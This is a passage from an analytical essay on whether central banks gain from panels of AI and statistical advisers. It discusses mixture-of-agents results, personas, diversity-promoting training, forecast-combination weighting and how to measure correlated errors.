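A more elaborate way to combine models is to have one of them read the others' answers and write a new answer. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined freely available models this way. The combination scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On this test, a GPT-4 judge compares each response with a reference answer, and a system's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

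Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether mixing different models was responsible. They had one model combine answers from six others, whose individual scores ranged from 25% to 53%. It scored 59.1% when it combined one answer from each. The same model scored 65.7% when all six answers came from the best-scoring of those models.

They then took three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics, and tried 13 mixtures of them. Six answers from the right specialist beat every mixture on every task:

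| Task | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six answers from the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Code | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 67.6% | 68.4% |

This comparison assumes the user knows which specialist to ask. When Li and colleagues used the best all-rounder for all three tasks, two mixtures beat it by only 0.17 and 0.35 points.

Across about 70 panels, an increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of answers was still associated with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points, while the same increase in members' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points. Adding an equally good second model to 30 answers from the first raised accuracy by about 2%, but adding a model that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%.

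Newer models show the same sensitivity to quality. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) reports that a model answering hard research questions alone was right 46.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 41.5% when it could draw on answers from three weaker models, and rose to 62% when the answers came from three stronger ones. The stronger models also had far more room to reason before answering.

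A central bank that buys from several developers should therefore choose models of similar quality. In Chen's tests, too, mixing helped when the models were similar in quality.

### Different training data

No comparison of language models so far has varied only the training data, but Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, did this with a much simpler forecasting model. It predicts each month's US inflation from the previous month's:

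next month's inflation = α + φ × this month's inflation + θ × this month's forecast error.

Stevanović fitted the equation to data from 1960 to 2020 and forecast 2021. The forecast averaged 3.5%, and actual inflation averaged 6.9%. The same equation fitted only to 1973–1980, the years of the oil shocks, gave 6.2%.

More sophisticated models did not help when they learned from the whole period. A model that switches between high- and low-inflation regimes forecast 3.3%. Five machine learning models, including a neural network, learned from 128 economic series, and their forecasts averaged 3.0%. A panel of all these models would have looked diverse but still missed the inflation.

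This is the best evidence that a builder can design an adviser to be right when the others are wrong, though its accuracy is poor the rest of the time. In the long run, the equation settles at an inflation rate of α/(1 − φ). That is 0.49/(1 − 0.86), or 3.5%, with the estimates from the whole period, and 0.83/(1 − 0.90), or about 8%, with the estimates from the 1970s. An adviser using the 1970s estimates would have raised false alarms throughout the 2010s, when inflation was usually below 2%.

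Such an adviser would also barely affect a combined forecast. If eight advisers forecast 3.5% and the ninth 6.2%, the median is 3.5% and the average 3.8%. The ninth is useful only as a dissenter, and a dissenter who objects at every meeting is easy to ignore. As a remedy, Stevanović tried giving more weight to past months when oil prices were changing about as fast as at the end of 2020. This version forecast 7.8% without anyone having to choose the 1970s, but its forecasts fluctuated as oil prices changed.

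The 1970s look like a more obvious choice in hindsight than they were at the time. But Stevanović reports making similar forecasts in May 2021, and most other start and end dates also gave high forecasts. The method would have worked in 1979 too. Still, two episodes are too few to tell how often such an adviser would be right.

Nobody could train a large language model this way, because far too little text survives from a single decade. Giving models different cut-off dates is easier but would probably achieve less, since two models whose data end a year apart still share nearly all their training data.

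Simulated data are a more promising substitute. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025) fitted a standard theoretical model of the US economy to data from 1947 to 1959 and used it to generate 10,000 artificial histories of 1,000 quarters each. They then trained a small transformer, the design behind most language models, on a mixture of 90% artificial and 10% real data. On the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, the transformer matched or beat a standard statistical model at predicting the range in which each of seven economic series would fall.

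This adviser has about 50,000 parameters and trains in minutes. Its training data is artificial and contains no newspaper text, so it cannot have picked up misconceptions from newspapers. It could still reproduce mistakes in the theory used to generate that data. Many central banks use similar theory in their own models, so this adviser's errors may be closer to those of central bank staff than a chatbot's errors are.

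### Why a persona is not a different adviser

Telling a language model to answer as someone who remembers the 1970s would be much cheaper. Stevanović also tried this, with Claude and ChatGPT. Each played an economist who had worked since the early 1970s and another who had started in the mid-2000s. Given the same data from early 2021, the older persona forecast higher inflation than the younger one, and the gap narrowed as the year's figures came in.

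So a persona can change a forecast as well as a preference. But the prompt only changes which parts of the model's knowledge most influence the answer, and adds no knowledge. Both models' training data also covered the inflation of 2021. Stevanović assumes that this raised both personas' forecasts equally, so the gap between them is informative, but neither forecast shows what the model would have predicted at the time.

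Suppose a model with no persona would recommend an interest rate 50 basis points too low. Told to act as a hawk, it recommends a rate 25 basis points higher, and told to act as a dove, 25 lower. The hawk's rate is 25 basis points too low and the dove's is 75 too low, so their average is still 50 too low. The instructions created the disagreement, as they did in the simulated FOMC, so averaging removes it and leaves the model's own error.

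*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) reports a test at the Bank of Italy in which GPT-4o answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as 2,368 different expert personas. In a typical round, the standard deviation of forecasts for the current year's inflation was 0.03 percentage points among the personas and 0.16 among the human forecasters. The middle half of the personas usually gave exactly the same number. With so little spread, nearly all the personas must err in the same direction whenever their median is off by more than about a tenth of a point.

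The personas were also no more accurate than 100 runs without personas. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human panel, though only six of the 50 rounds came after its training data ended.

Rewording the question may be a better use of the prompt. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), one model answered several interpretations of the same yes-or-no question, and its majority answer was often more accurate than that of different models answering a single interpretation. Rewording can correct a model's misreading of the question, but not its mistaken beliefs about how the economy works.

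### Training that rewards difference

Repeating the same training with a different random seed does little to make a model's errors different. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two models built on the same base. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second model added only 0.11 to the panel's effective number.

Developers can instead reward difference directly. In negative correlation learning, several models train together, and each one's penalty is

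(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²,

where fᵢ is the model's forecast, y the outcome, f̄ the panel's average forecast and λ the strength of the reward for standing apart. By the diversity formula from earlier, if λ is 1 the average penalty equals the panel's squared error. Three models that forecast 3%, 4% and 5% then get the same average penalty as three that all forecast 4%, if 4% is right. The panel is accurate in both cases, but in the first case two of its members have become worse advisers.

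*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related objection that the method pushes models to disagree even when they are right. The study trained models one after another, each time giving more weight to what the earlier ones had got wrong. On unfamiliar data, this was no better than training each model separately from a random starting point.

*CORE* (2026) applies the idea to language models by rewarding them for correct answers and for reasoning that overlaps less with their peers'. A model that fails gets a second attempt with a hint from one that succeeded. This training needs problems with known answers, which interest-rate decisions do not have. A simulated economy could supply such problems, but every adviser would then learn the simulator's mistakes.

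The kind of difference that training rewards also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning were no less likely to choose the same wrong option on tests. Such shared errors were somewhat less common (a partial correlation of about −0.22) between models that differed more in how they produced text, as measured by how little one model's answers helped a program compress the other's. Rewarding models for expressing different opinions might therefore make their debates more varied without reducing the errors they share.

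### Different information for each adviser

Dividing the briefing pack among the advisers will make their errors less correlated, but it won't necessarily make the panel more accurate. Suppose four surveys each give an estimate of the right interest rate with an independent error of 40 basis points, and each adviser adds an independent misreading of 20 basis points.

If all four advisers read all four surveys, each is typically off by 28 basis points, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and their average is typically off by 22. If each reads a different survey, each is typically off by 45, their errors are uncorrelated, and their average is again off by 22. Splitting the surveys makes the errors independent, but each adviser loses enough accuracy to cancel the benefit.

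The result is worse when the answer depends on combining facts. In the study that compared weaker and stronger panels, Kim also gave three copies of one model different documents and had another model combine their final answers. Accuracy was 13 to 16 percentage points lower than when a single model answered directly from the evidence. When the combining model could also read the documents, it made up the loss on one set of questions. On the other set, accuracy rose only from 75% to 81%, compared with 91% from the documents alone, so the three answers had evidently misled it.

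Giving advisers new information is more useful than dividing the existing information among them. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) combined three forecasts, one based on past inflation, one on economy-wide data, and one on microdata, the detailed records behind the totals. Before 2020, the combination did about as well as the forecast from past inflation alone. After 2020, it did better at every horizon, as the program shifted weight to the microdata. A central bank could do something similar by giving one adviser the reports of its regional agents, as long as the other advisers keep the full briefing pack.

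### Different kinds of model, and how to weight them

Economists have combined forecasts from different kinds of models since the 1960s. Structural models forecast from a theory of how households and firms behave, while statistical models extrapolate from past data. A language model learns mostly from text, so it may well make different mistakes from either.

In a 2004 study summarised in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), James Stock and Mark Watson found that combined forecasts often did well compared with single models. The best weightings usually depended little or not at all on past performance. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, also concludes that a simple average often beats more sophisticated weightings, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle.

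Much of the explanation is that the best weights are hard to estimate. Suppose two forecasters typically miss by σ₁ = 30 and σ₂ = 33 basis points, with an error correlation ρ of 0.6. The best weight on the first is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) = 62%.

With that weight, the combination typically misses by 28.0 basis points, compared with 28.2 for equal weights. But an estimate of the weight from 40 past forecasts is typically off by about 16 percentage points, which raises the typical miss to 28.3. Estimated weights beat equal ones only after about 70 forecasts, or more than 17 years of quarterly data.

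Equal weights do badly when one forecaster is much worse than the other. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, therefore distinguish combining forecasts to match the best one from combining them to beat it. They recommend treating the simple average as one more candidate forecast.

The puzzle has exceptions. In *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025), weights that changed over time beat equal weights and all six individual models at forecasting US inflation from 1970 to 2009. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) uses a language model to check experts' records for biases and then combine their forecasts, and reports that this can improve accuracy. However, this method also lets that one model's errors directly affect the final forecast.

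A central bank could start by averaging, with equal weights, the forecasts of a structural model, a statistical model and a language model that have been about equally accurate. Decades of research suggest that this would improve forecasts in ordinary times. It would give less protection in a year like 2021, when very different statistical models failed together because they were based on the same historical data.

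### Measuring correlation from a bank's own record

A central bank could test whether its AI advisers fail differently by recording their forecasts. Before each meeting, the advisers, the staff and the committee members would each forecast next quarter's inflation without seeing the others' numbers. The bank would note the exact version of each model. Once the inflation figures were out, it would subtract each forecaster's average error, which measures bias, from their individual errors and calculate the correlation between the remaining errors. It could then compare the correlation among models with that among people.

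The estimate would be rough for years. If *r* is the correlation measured from *n* independent forecasts, the quantity ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a measured correlation of 0.5, this gives:

| Forecasts in the record | 95% range for the true correlation | Most that any number of such advisers could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (three years of meetings) | 0.12 to 0.75 | 1.3 to 8.3 |
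| 40 (five years) | 0.22 to 0.70 | 1.4 to 4.5 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 1.8 to 2.4 |

After three years, the bank could not tell whether a large panel was equivalent to eight independent advisers or barely more than one. Year-ahead forecasts would be even less informative, because those made at successive meetings mostly cover the same months.

Even if rate decisions had known correct answers, a few dozen would be too few to estimate precisely how often all the advisers fail together. Chen found that all the models failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems, which is compatible with a true joint failure rate between 2.6% and 17.6%. If a central bank's advisers were never all wrong in 40 decisions, the true rate could still be 7%.

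The bank can collect data on its advisers' errors faster by having them forecast many series, such as wages, rents and food prices, although errors in related series are not fully independent. It can also reconstruct decades of errors by refitting structural and statistical models, though not language models, to the data available at past dates. Even a long record will consist mostly of ordinary quarters, and an episode like 2021 may add only one or two independent observations.
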